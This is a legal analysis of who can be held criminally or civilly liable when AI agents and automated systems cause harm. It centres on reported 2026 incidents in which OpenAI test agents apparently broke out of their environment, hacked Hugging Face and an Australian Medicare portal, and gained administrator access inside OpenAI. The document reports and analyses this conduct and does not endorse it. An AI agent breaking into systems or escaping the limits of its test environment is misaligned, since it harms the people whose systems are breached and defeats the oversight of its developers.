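The conduct element is wider in Australia than in the United States. Under Australia's Criminal Code, people cause unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, even if they never touch the other computer themselves. Building an agent, removing its safeguards and connecting it to the internet could well qualify. The offence also covers conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so it does not matter that the staff were outside the country.

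The data was probably "restricted", meaning that an access control system protected it. The interface let the public request statistics but not read internal settings, and that probably counts as restricting access, even if it did so badly. The defence could argue that no such system protected the data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that its model had made the server carry out instructions through the public interface, without an account or password.

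Proving fault is again the main difficulty. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie says AI agents are "a poor fit" for hacking offences. An agent has no legal personality, so the prosecution would have to prove the intent and knowledge of the person or company that deployed it. Hattie thinks this would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

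Australian law, however, is slightly more favourable to prosecutors than the CFAA. Under the Criminal Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", wording also used in Article 30 of the Rome Statute. This definition seems to cover a manager who authorises a billion runs knowing that some will end in break-ins, at least if it is enough to know that *some* computer will be affected.

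They do not obviously cover anyone at OpenAI on 19 June. As far as is known, nobody understood by then that such break-ins were practically certain, and the agent's task was ordinary research. On the published facts, a conviction over the Medicare portal looks unlikely.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, nevertheless told Information Age that Australia ought to prosecute. He called the company's security "woeful" and said it could simply have disconnected its computers from the internet. This is a strong argument that OpenAI was negligent, since the precaution was easy and the danger serious. Disconnection may not be practical for an agent whose task is to find things out online. Such a task could run on saved copies of web pages, but failing to take either precaution does not prove intent.

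OpenAI's slowness to report the breach angered people further. It had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, and it used an address for security tips from the public. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI's delay could not make the June access intentional, but it might support a charge under a law requiring prompt reporting.

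The Australian government plans such a law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced an AI safety regulator, which could impose large penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its agencies, including that officials consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules. The agencies also suggested an offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

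That remark is close to a concession that people can make this argument now. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said there would "obviously be legal consequences". When a reporter asked at the November announcement whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The government expects to introduce its legislation in 2027.

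### What police and prosecutors have done

By early December 2026, no American or Australian prosecutor was known to have charged anyone over the intrusions. AP reported in late September that the FBI had not announced any investigation. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish people who had lawfully made something that a criminal then took and changed.

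OpenAI's models attacked during the company's own tests, not after a criminal had taken them, so Patel's second example does not describe what happened. His first category is also narrower than the criminal law, because it would exclude an employee who built an agent for lawful research, discovered that it was hacking a hospital and let it continue. Attorney General Todd Blanche described a broader group when he said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

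State attorneys general acted sooner, mostly with civil powers. In early August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticising the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to keep its documents and halt some high-risk cybersecurity tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Later that month, Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

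The demand to keep documents may matter most. A criminal case would depend on who saw which alert and when, and prosecutors could prove this only from internal messages and monitoring records.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told AP that investigators would ask what the companies knew and what guardrails they had. He compared the problem to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible even though they did not want the tiger to hurt anyone. The comparison explains why many people think OpenAI should answer for its agents, but it describes responsibility for a known danger, while the CFAA is more like a law that punishes only owners who set the tiger on someone.

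### California's civil suit

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the two main parts of the company, in San Francisco. The suit also lists up to 100 defendants the state has yet to identify but, unlike Florida's, does not name Altman.

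The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, deliberately left out safeguards while testing them, and then used a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

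Developers need to learn what a model can do without its safeguards, so testing it without them is not careless in itself. But the test environment then becomes the main protection for everyone else, so a reasonable developer would check it with particular care. This is probably the strongest part of California's case. The complaint is less persuasive when it says that agents attacked foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, the description makes the breach sound worse than the Australian documents do.

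California relies on public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not have to prove that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face. To show deception, it can compare OpenAI's public statements about strict controls and constant monitoring with what the company did. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" in developing models without adequate safeguards. A court could accept that allegation in full and still not find intentional access under the CFAA.

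A civil suit offers limited remedies. The state wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total might be far higher if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. An injunction could matter more if it dictated how the company tests its models.

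The suit may also produce evidence of whether anyone noticed the escaped agents in time, if a judge orders OpenAI to hand over more documents. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

In a reply reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. This could help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, since courts look at what others in an industry do. But a whole industry can be careless, and the other companies' incidents make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. California's claims remain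 allegations until a court has tested them.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in the criminal law. On 1 October 2026 they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make a developer liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute.

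The test for developers would not require anyone to have intended the access, so it removes the obstacle that protects OpenAI under the present Act. Its negligence standard concerns only what the agent can do, not whether it will attack a particular computer. Any developer of a leading model would now find it hard to deny knowing that the model can hack, so in practice cases would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. On California's version of the facts, OpenAI's precautions in July were probably not reasonable, since it had not made sure that the test environment was closed.

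The test for operators is less clear. Taken literally, it combines the operator's knowledge with the agent's recklessness, but a machine cannot be reckless in the legal sense. A few days earlier, Hawley had described his plan more simply as liability for reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). An office worker who gives an agent a risky task and a vague instruction may be aware of some danger without knowing that the agent will hack anyone. That worker could be liable under a recklessness test if the risk was serious and unjustified, but not under a knowledge test.

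Treating developers and users differently makes sense because a developer can test an agent, limit its abilities and watch it across many runs, while most users have to trust what the developer tells them. In the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so prosecutors could have chosen whichever test was easier to meet. The harder cases will involve models that anyone can download and alter, because a user may remove reasonable safeguards that the developer built. A court would then have to decide whether the developer should have expected this and, if so, whether releasing the model at all was reasonable.

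Murphy said that executives could go to prison, but the developer's test seems to suit companies better than individuals. Poor precautions usually result from many decisions about budgets, deadlines and staffing, and a prosecutor would have to connect a particular executive to the failure. Prison for mere negligence would also be a large change to a statute that has required intent for unauthorised access since 1986. Lawmakers could make this fairer by requiring gross negligence for prison sentences and leaving ordinary carelessness to fines or civil claims.

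Bailey has a different objection to changing the CFAA. He told CyberScoop that such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, so it is unclear whether an amendment aimed at AI agents would help. This objection has some merit, because a careless developer of an ordinary self-copying program can do the same kind of harm. But Congress could meet it by making it an offence to negligently release any software that can break into computers by itself. Ohm went further than the bill and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Victims would then not have to prove what precautions were reasonable, but strict liability would be hard to justify as a basis for imprisonment.

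The political objections are more about China than criminal law. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee that held the September hearing emphasised the need to stay ahead in AI. The day before the hearing, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that AI labs want an exemption from liability and that he opposes it.

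There was no public sign of a vote on the bill by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if it becomes law, prosecutors cannot apply it to the 2026 intrusions, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted.

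## How a company comes to be guilty of a crime

A company has no mind that could be guilty, so before a court can convict it, the law has to settle whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Countries have different rules for this, and most of them depend on a person having done the harm. Sheila Polk never explained whether the difficulty of attributing guilt to a company was why she found no case against Uber.

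### The American rule

Under respondeat superior, an American company is guilty of a crime if an employee or agent commits it within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, after traffic managers at the New York Central railway paid illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. The employee can be quite junior, and the company is guilty even if it had forbidden the crime. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels over a purchasing agent's threats to a supplier, even though the threats violated his instructions.

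The rule is broad, but it still makes a company guilty only if a human being is guilty. If a machine does the harm, prosecutors have to find an employee who committed an offence through the machine, for example by recklessly releasing it.

Michigan has gone a little further with a 2016 statute that treats an automated driving system as the driver when a court decides whether a car obeyed traffic law. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend cites a scholar who infers that manufacturers should be liable for crimes caused by faulty hardware or software. The statute may well settle who was driving, but it does not give the software a state of mind, so it works much better for speeding charges than for manslaughter charges.

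### Adding up what employees know

Large companies divide up their work, so there may be no single employee who knows enough to be guilty. Prosecutors can use the Bank of New England case of 1987 to get round this. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer took out more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports.

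The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction. The offence also had to be wilful, and the court allowed the jury to infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks this kind of "collective scienter" could help courts attribute harm by AI to companies, because it looks at the enterprise as a whole. But American courts disagree about how far it goes. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it in a civil fraud case, because several employees may each know something innocent without anyone meaning to deceive.

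Suppose that the engineer in the minibus case worked for the munition's manufacturer, and that a sales manager there knew the army planned to launch at dusk. A court could not convict either of them by counting what the other knew. But on the Bank of New England theory, the manufacturer knew both facts, which might be enough for an offence based on knowledge or recklessness. Combined knowledge would not be enough for the hacking offence that OpenAI's agents would have committed if they were people, because that offence requires someone to have wanted the access.

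The theory also combines only what people know. If a fleet of cars records thousands of near misses and no employee ever looks at the data, the company probably does not know about them, unless someone deliberately avoided looking.

### Directing minds and senior managers in England

For most crimes that require fault, prosecutors under English law traditionally had to prove it in someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". In the leading case, Tesco v Nattrass (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check.

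Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was to blame. The House of Lords held that the manager was another person. He ran one of several hundred shops and took orders from his superiors, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's.

The need to prove fault by someone senior makes a large company harder to convict than a small one whose owner does everything. In 1990 the manslaughter prosecution of the company that operated the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise collapsed because prosecutors could not prove gross negligence by anyone senior enough. In 2018 the High Court held that even the chief executive of Barclays was not the bank's directing mind for a fundraising that the board had kept under its own control.

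Parliament relaxed the test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, set out to extend the rule to all offences. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the senior-manager test as the English position without limiting it to economic crime. Any extension covers only later conduct, so prosecutors would still need a directing mind to charge a company with manslaughter or hacking over earlier conduct.

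Software cannot meet either test. A system that plans every delivery for a supermarket chain may matter more to the business than most of its managers, but it is not an individual. The rules help prosecutors when a senior manager knowingly releases a dangerous system, because the company then shares the manager's guilt, but they do not make the company guilty if no person committed an offence.

### Corporate culture in Australia

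Australia's federal Criminal Code also attributes fault to the organisation itself. When an offence requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, a company meets that requirement if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and ordinary practice.

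When deciding whether a company was negligent, a court may add together the conduct of any number of its employees. Evidence of negligence can include poor supervision or the lack of an adequate system for passing information to the people who need it. The minibus case is very close to the second of these. A manufacturer with no procedure for getting the dusk figures to its customers could be negligent as a company even if each employee had done their job passably.

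The Code still requires the conduct element to be committed by an employee, agent or officer, and it has no separate rule for machines. A prosecutor would have to base that element on something a person did, such as connecting an AI agent to the internet without its safeguards. This works best for offences that punish anyone who *causes* a result. Courts have rarely applied the culture provisions, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a company that tolerated rule-breaking by its software but never by its staff.

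### Corporate manslaughter in Britain

The failed ferry prosecution was one reason for the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation commits an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior management ran the activity must be a substantial element of the breach, but prosecutors do not have to prove that any one manager was guilty.

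This rule works best for harm caused by machines, because it does not depend on who or what made the last mistake. If Uber's test car had killed Elaine Herzberg in Manchester, a jury could have considered all the company's failings together: software that did not allow for pedestrians away from crossings, disabled emergency brakes, a smaller crew and cabin videos that managers seldom watched. The jury would then have had to decide whether these failings were gross and whether senior managers were responsible for enough of them. A conviction would have been quite possible. A company that had tested its cars thoroughly would have had a good defence, even if one of them had killed someone.

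The Act requires a death, so it cannot be used against hacking. It also exempts military combat operations and does not cover fatal injuries suffered abroad, so it would not apply to the minibus. It has not entirely removed the old bias against small companies. The first company convicted under the Act, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, a small firm whose geologist died when a trench collapsed on him. Many of the later convictions were also of smaller firms, probably because their senior managers are closer to the work.

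### Treating the AI as an employee

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would keep respondeat superior but change who counts as an employee. According to Slabe, he argues that the law relies on an outdated assumption that a company can act only through human beings, and that a court should therefore treat an AI's acts as those of the company that controls it and gains from its work.

Diamantis defines control as the power to design an algorithm, switch it off, modify it or override its decisions. Weigend reports that Diamantis also requires the company to benefit, because control alone would cover too many companies. A firm that designed a program years ago and gave it away might have had one of these powers, but it gains nothing when a stranger uses the program.

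This supplies the conduct element but no state of mind. Diamantis would let a court infer one from patterns of harmful conduct. Hundreds of agents that steal passwords to reach the same files do look as if they share a goal, and a jury would readily infer one if they were people. But a pattern can also consist of mistakes. The munition in the minibus case misidentifies civilian vehicles at a steady rate, and nobody would say it is trying to. A court would therefore have to ask whether the harm served the system's task, as well as how often it happened. Even then, it might attribute to a company a purpose that everyone working there had tried to prevent.

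Slabe objects that respondeat superior would make a careful company as guilty as a careless one. The same is true when the offender is human, although American prosecutors and judges can consider a compliance programme when deciding charges and sentences. Slabe's practical objection is harder to answer. Prosecutors would need to prove the pattern, and METR's work has shown how complex and expensive it is to investigate what such systems did. Slabe would rather create an offence of failing to prevent the harm.

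Petrin doubts that the law often needs to treat AI as an agent, because harm usually results from a company's failures in design, testing, warning or supervision. He allows two exceptions: harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require an intent or knowledge that no person had. The intrusions of 2026 seem to fit the exception for missing intent, which suggests that such cases may be rare but do occur.

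### Weigend on robots and corporate crime

Thomas Weigend, a German criminal lawyer, compares two justifications for convicting companies. The first is that certain decision-makers are the company's alter ego, so their crimes are its crimes. The second is that the company deserves punishment because it organised itself badly. Austrian law combines the two by making a company liable for its managers' offences, and for an employee's offence if management could have prevented it, or made it much harder, by taking due care.

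Weigend thinks the alter ego theory does not suit robots, because a robot makes no blameworthy decision that a court could transfer to the company. He thinks it works much better to hold the company liable for organising itself badly. A company does so if it fails to check how its robots behave, or uses one without being able to predict that it will act safely, whether or not anyone can explain the accident. He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and supervise it. He also worries that if companies answered only for their human staff, some might replace employees with robots to escape liability.

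He would nevertheless require proof that the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or supervising the robot, and could have avoided the harm with proper care. He argues that convicting a company whenever its robot hurts someone would discourage useful technology. He would also limit liability to companies that both control the robot and benefit from it, as Diamantis does.

Weigend's negligence requirement is fair, but it limits how much of the responsibility gap his rule would close. He wants a special rule for accidents that nobody can trace to a particular human source, including those that result from a machine's "unforeseeable defective self-teaching". But if the defect was unforeseeable, it is hard to see how the company could have been negligent. The rule would help mainly when the company was plainly careless but nobody can identify the careless employee. He also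 leaves legislators to choose among the designer, manufacturer, programmer, seller and corporate owner, which could be the most contested question for a self-driving car.

Weigend takes seriously a more basic objection to punishing companies, which is that a company has no conscience and its fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. He regards corporate criminal liability as a product of pragmatism more than of consistent theory. Germany has so far used administrative fines instead, and a bill with tougher corporate sanctions failed there in 2021.

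### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX carried software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, killing 157. According to the federal appeals court for Texas, the pilots were unfamiliar with changes that Boeing had made to the system (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 5th Cir. 2026).

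In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with killing anyone. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) attributes the offense to two of Boeing's technical pilots, who deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided how much new training the 737 MAX required. Boeing saved an estimated $243.6 million by avoiding training in full flight simulators.

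This charge did not require prosecutors to prove anything about what the software "knew", because the crime was deception and people had done the deceiving. Respondeat superior then made Boeing criminally responsible for the pilots' deception, although the agreement states that senior management did not facilitate it and that other employees had told different FAA officials about the system's wider role. The table applies the other rules to the same facts.

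| Rule | Would the two pilots' deception make Boeing guilty? |
|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Yes, because they acted within their jobs and partly for Boeing's benefit |
| Directing mind | No, unless someone at the very top took part |
| Senior manager | Probably not, because technical pilots do not run a substantial part of the business |
| Australian corporate culture | Possibly, if Boeing's culture tolerated misleading regulators |
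| British corporate manslaughter | Not by itself; prosecutors would have to show that senior managers' handling of safety was a gross breach that caused the deaths |

Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted the facts and the prosecutors promised to drop the charge if it kept to the agreement's terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and less than a tenth of it a fine. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

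Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Under the deal, it would have paid a further $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

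The parties ended the prosecution with the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) rather than return with a stricter plea. Boeing kept the same fine and spending commitment, added $444.5 million for the victims' families, and again admitted responsibility. A compliance consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, though he disagreed with the decision to drop it. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) calls the government's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. But a judge may refuse to dismiss a charge only if prosecutors act in bad faith or give no real reasons, and he found neither.

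The government had pointed to a jury's acquittal of one of the technical pilots, whose main defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture. O'Connor saw no inconsistency, since the case against the company also targeted its culture. That focus on culture is hard to reconcile with the 2021 agreement, in which the Justice Department attributed the deception to two people and imposed no monitor because, it said, the misconduct was "neither pervasive across the organization" nor the work of many employees. Three years later, having convicted nobody, the department blamed the whole company for failing to prevent fraud.

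The families lost their last appeals in 2026. On 31 March the Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

### Air France flight 447

French prosecutors brought a manslaughter charge against Air France and Airbus over a disaster involving automation, the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. The pilots stalled the plane, which Airbus had built, after ice blocked its speed sensors.

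In France, a company is guilty of offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. An individual who only indirectly caused a death can be convicted of involuntary manslaughter only if their fault was serious or deliberate, but a company can be convicted for ordinary negligence. Prosecutors must still prove that the negligence certainly contributed to the death.

The defendants won on that point at first. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeals court revived it. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

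On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both Airbus and Air France. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court's list of their faults, describes each fault as an "indirect but certain" contribution to the deaths. Airbus had classed the sensor failure as "major" instead of "dangerous", which kept regulators from ordering changes to procedures and training. It had also been slow to warn airlines, had not introduced a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall, and had chosen a cockpit display that did not show the origin of the failure. Air France had not trained its crews for this situation and had underestimated similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

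The judges rejected the argument that only the pilots' mistakes caused the crash. They reasoned that a proper stall procedure would have let the crew react correctly, and cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It is harder to know whether this crew would have followed the procedure in the dark without speed readings, which may be why two courts reached opposite conclusions about causation.

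The judgment matters for autonomous systems because the last human error did not excuse the companies' earlier ones. A company that leaves its staff unprepared for the moment when automation disengages can be responsible for what they do next. The head of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Madeleine Clare Elish had used the same crash as an example of blame falling on the nearest operators.

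The convictions could still be overturned. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position prosecutors took at the first trial.

### What a conviction adds

The appeal court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the legal maximum. Each fine amounts to less than €1,000 per person who died and, according to Insurance Journal, equals a few minutes of either company's revenue. The maximum does not rise with the number of victims. In September 2026 a Paris court imposed the same fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026).

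Boeing's fines came to $487.2 million, more than 1,800 times as much as Airbus's, but no court convicted Boeing. A conviction publicly declares that a company did wrong in a way that a negotiated payment does not. This mattered to relatives of the French victims, who cared about the companies' reputations.

A conviction can also give a court continuing power over the company. American judges can put a company on probation for up to five years, order it to reform, and appoint or approve an outside monitor to check whether the reforms are real. Slabe suggests that a conviction over harm by AI could support an order to withdraw a model or withhold one of its capabilities. For a wealthy developer, such an order would probably matter more than a fine.

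Government agencies may also bar a convicted company from public contracts (debarment). This could ruin a defence contractor, but agencies have discretion and may be reluctant to exclude a supplier they depend on. Boeing remained a major contractor after a 1989 conviction over confidential military planning documents.

One reason prosecutors settle is that they fear a conviction would do too much damage. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice during the collapse of Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies and fell apart, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A settlement avoids that danger and gets money to victims without the delay and uncertainty of a trial. Some families of the Boeing crash victims supported the 2025 agreement.

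Others complained that it let Boeing pay to avoid a conviction. They had reason to distrust the process, because in 2020 the Justice Department told a families' representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it then negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. The families' lawyer points out in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026.

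The change of monitor makes the families' complaint more persuasive. In 2024 prosecutors insisted that Boeing could not reform without independent supervision, and O'Connor agreed. A year later prosecutors accepted a consultant whom Boeing would select. The US Department of Justice alone decides whether Boeing has kept the terms of the settlement. If it decides that Boeing has, the families probably cannot dispute that decision in any court.

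## Offences of failing to prevent harm

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when a listed harm occurs, unless it proves that it had reasonable safeguards. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a manager was guilty, and under the newest proposals for AI they would not have to prove that any person was. Boeing, by contrast, was guilty because two of its pilots had lied.

### Section 199 and the dishonest associate

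Britain has had an offence of failing to prevent bribery since 2010 and one of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion since 2017. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* added an offence of failing to prevent fraud from 1 September 2025. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations, which meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

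Suppose a bank's salesman lies to customers about the interest on a loan. To convict the bank, the prosecution must prove three things:

1. The salesman was "associated" with the bank. Employees, agents and subsidiaries are, and so is anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the bank.
2. He committed one of the listed fraud offences, which means proving that he was dishonest.
3. He intended to benefit the bank, directly or indirectly, or a client he was serving on its behalf. He may also have wanted a commission for himself.

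The bank is then guilty even if no manager knew about the fraud. It has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) notes that the bank is also not liable if it was the victim. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

Suppose the salesman were instead an AI agent that had learned that customers sign sooner when it quotes a false rate. The customers would lose the same money, but the bank would commit no offence under section 199, however poor its checks were, because the associate has to be a person and no person was dishonest. If a manager discovered the false quotes and kept the agent running for the sales, the manager might be guilty of fraud and the bank of failing to prevent it.

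The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* calls section 199 a strict liability offence. This is true for the company, because the prosecution need not prove any fault by senior management, but somebody must still have meant to deceive. A large company can therefore be convicted under section 199 even if its directors knew nothing of the fraud, but the offence does not close the responsibility gap that arises when nobody meant to deceive.

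### Dotterweich and Park

An older American model, the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, makes it a crime to ship adulterated or mislabelled food or drugs, even by mistake. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or mislabelled. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not reach a verdict on the company.

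In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, without requiring proof that he knew anything was wrong. The majority held that anyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden shipment could be guilty. It reasoned that Congress had preferred to place the burden on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on consumers, who could do nothing about it. Justice Murphy, joined by Justice Rutledge, dissented, arguing that guilt is personal. Both also dissented in Yamashita just over two years later.

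John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats or mice in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They wrote to Park about Baltimore, and he was told that the manager there was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and still found signs of rodents. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Being powerless to prevent it would have been a defence, and if Park had produced some evidence of this, the prosecution would have had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

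Slabe treats the two cases as proof that American law can separate the forbidden act from the fault, but neither goes as far as a new AI offence would. Park was fined $250 in total, although in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers, father and son, after salmonella in their eggs made people ill. An officer can be liable in this way only if a statute already punishes the act without fault. No federal statute does that when an AI agent breaks into a computer or a self-driving car kills someone. Medical software may be an exception, since the 1938 Act also covers medical devices.

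### Slabe's offence for AI companies

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Slabe proposed an offence modelled on section 199 but not requiring a dishonest associate. A company would commit the offence if it developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. Using the system internally would count as deployment. The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

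OpenAI could hardly have disputed the second element in the Hugging Face case, because it built the models and was running them itself. The trial would have been about whether the harm reached the threshold and whether the company had properly checked its test environment. The same offence could apply to the Florida State University shooting if ChatGPT materially assisted the gunman, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to help him.

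The threshold would need careful drafting. Section 199 covers only conduct that is already a crime, while Slabe is based on harm, so that prosecutors need not fit a machine's behaviour into an offence written for people. But an agent can cause harm lawfully. If it switches to a cheaper supplier and the old supplier goes bankrupt, the loss might exceed any monetary threshold Congress set. Legislators could exclude such losses by listing the kinds of harm that count, such as death, serious injury and intrusion into computers.

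The words "developed and deployed" also leave out some obvious defendants. A hospital that connects someone else's model to its drug pumps without testing it has deployed the system but not developed it. The manufacturer of the minibus munition developed the weapon, but the army used it, so a court would have to decide whether selling it counted as deployment.

Slabe also cites the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. This shows that Congress will punish bad compliance in itself. But it supports his proposal only in part, because the crime requires wilfulness, a kind of fault that his offence would not require.

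### Strict liability for users, and a company's machine as the company

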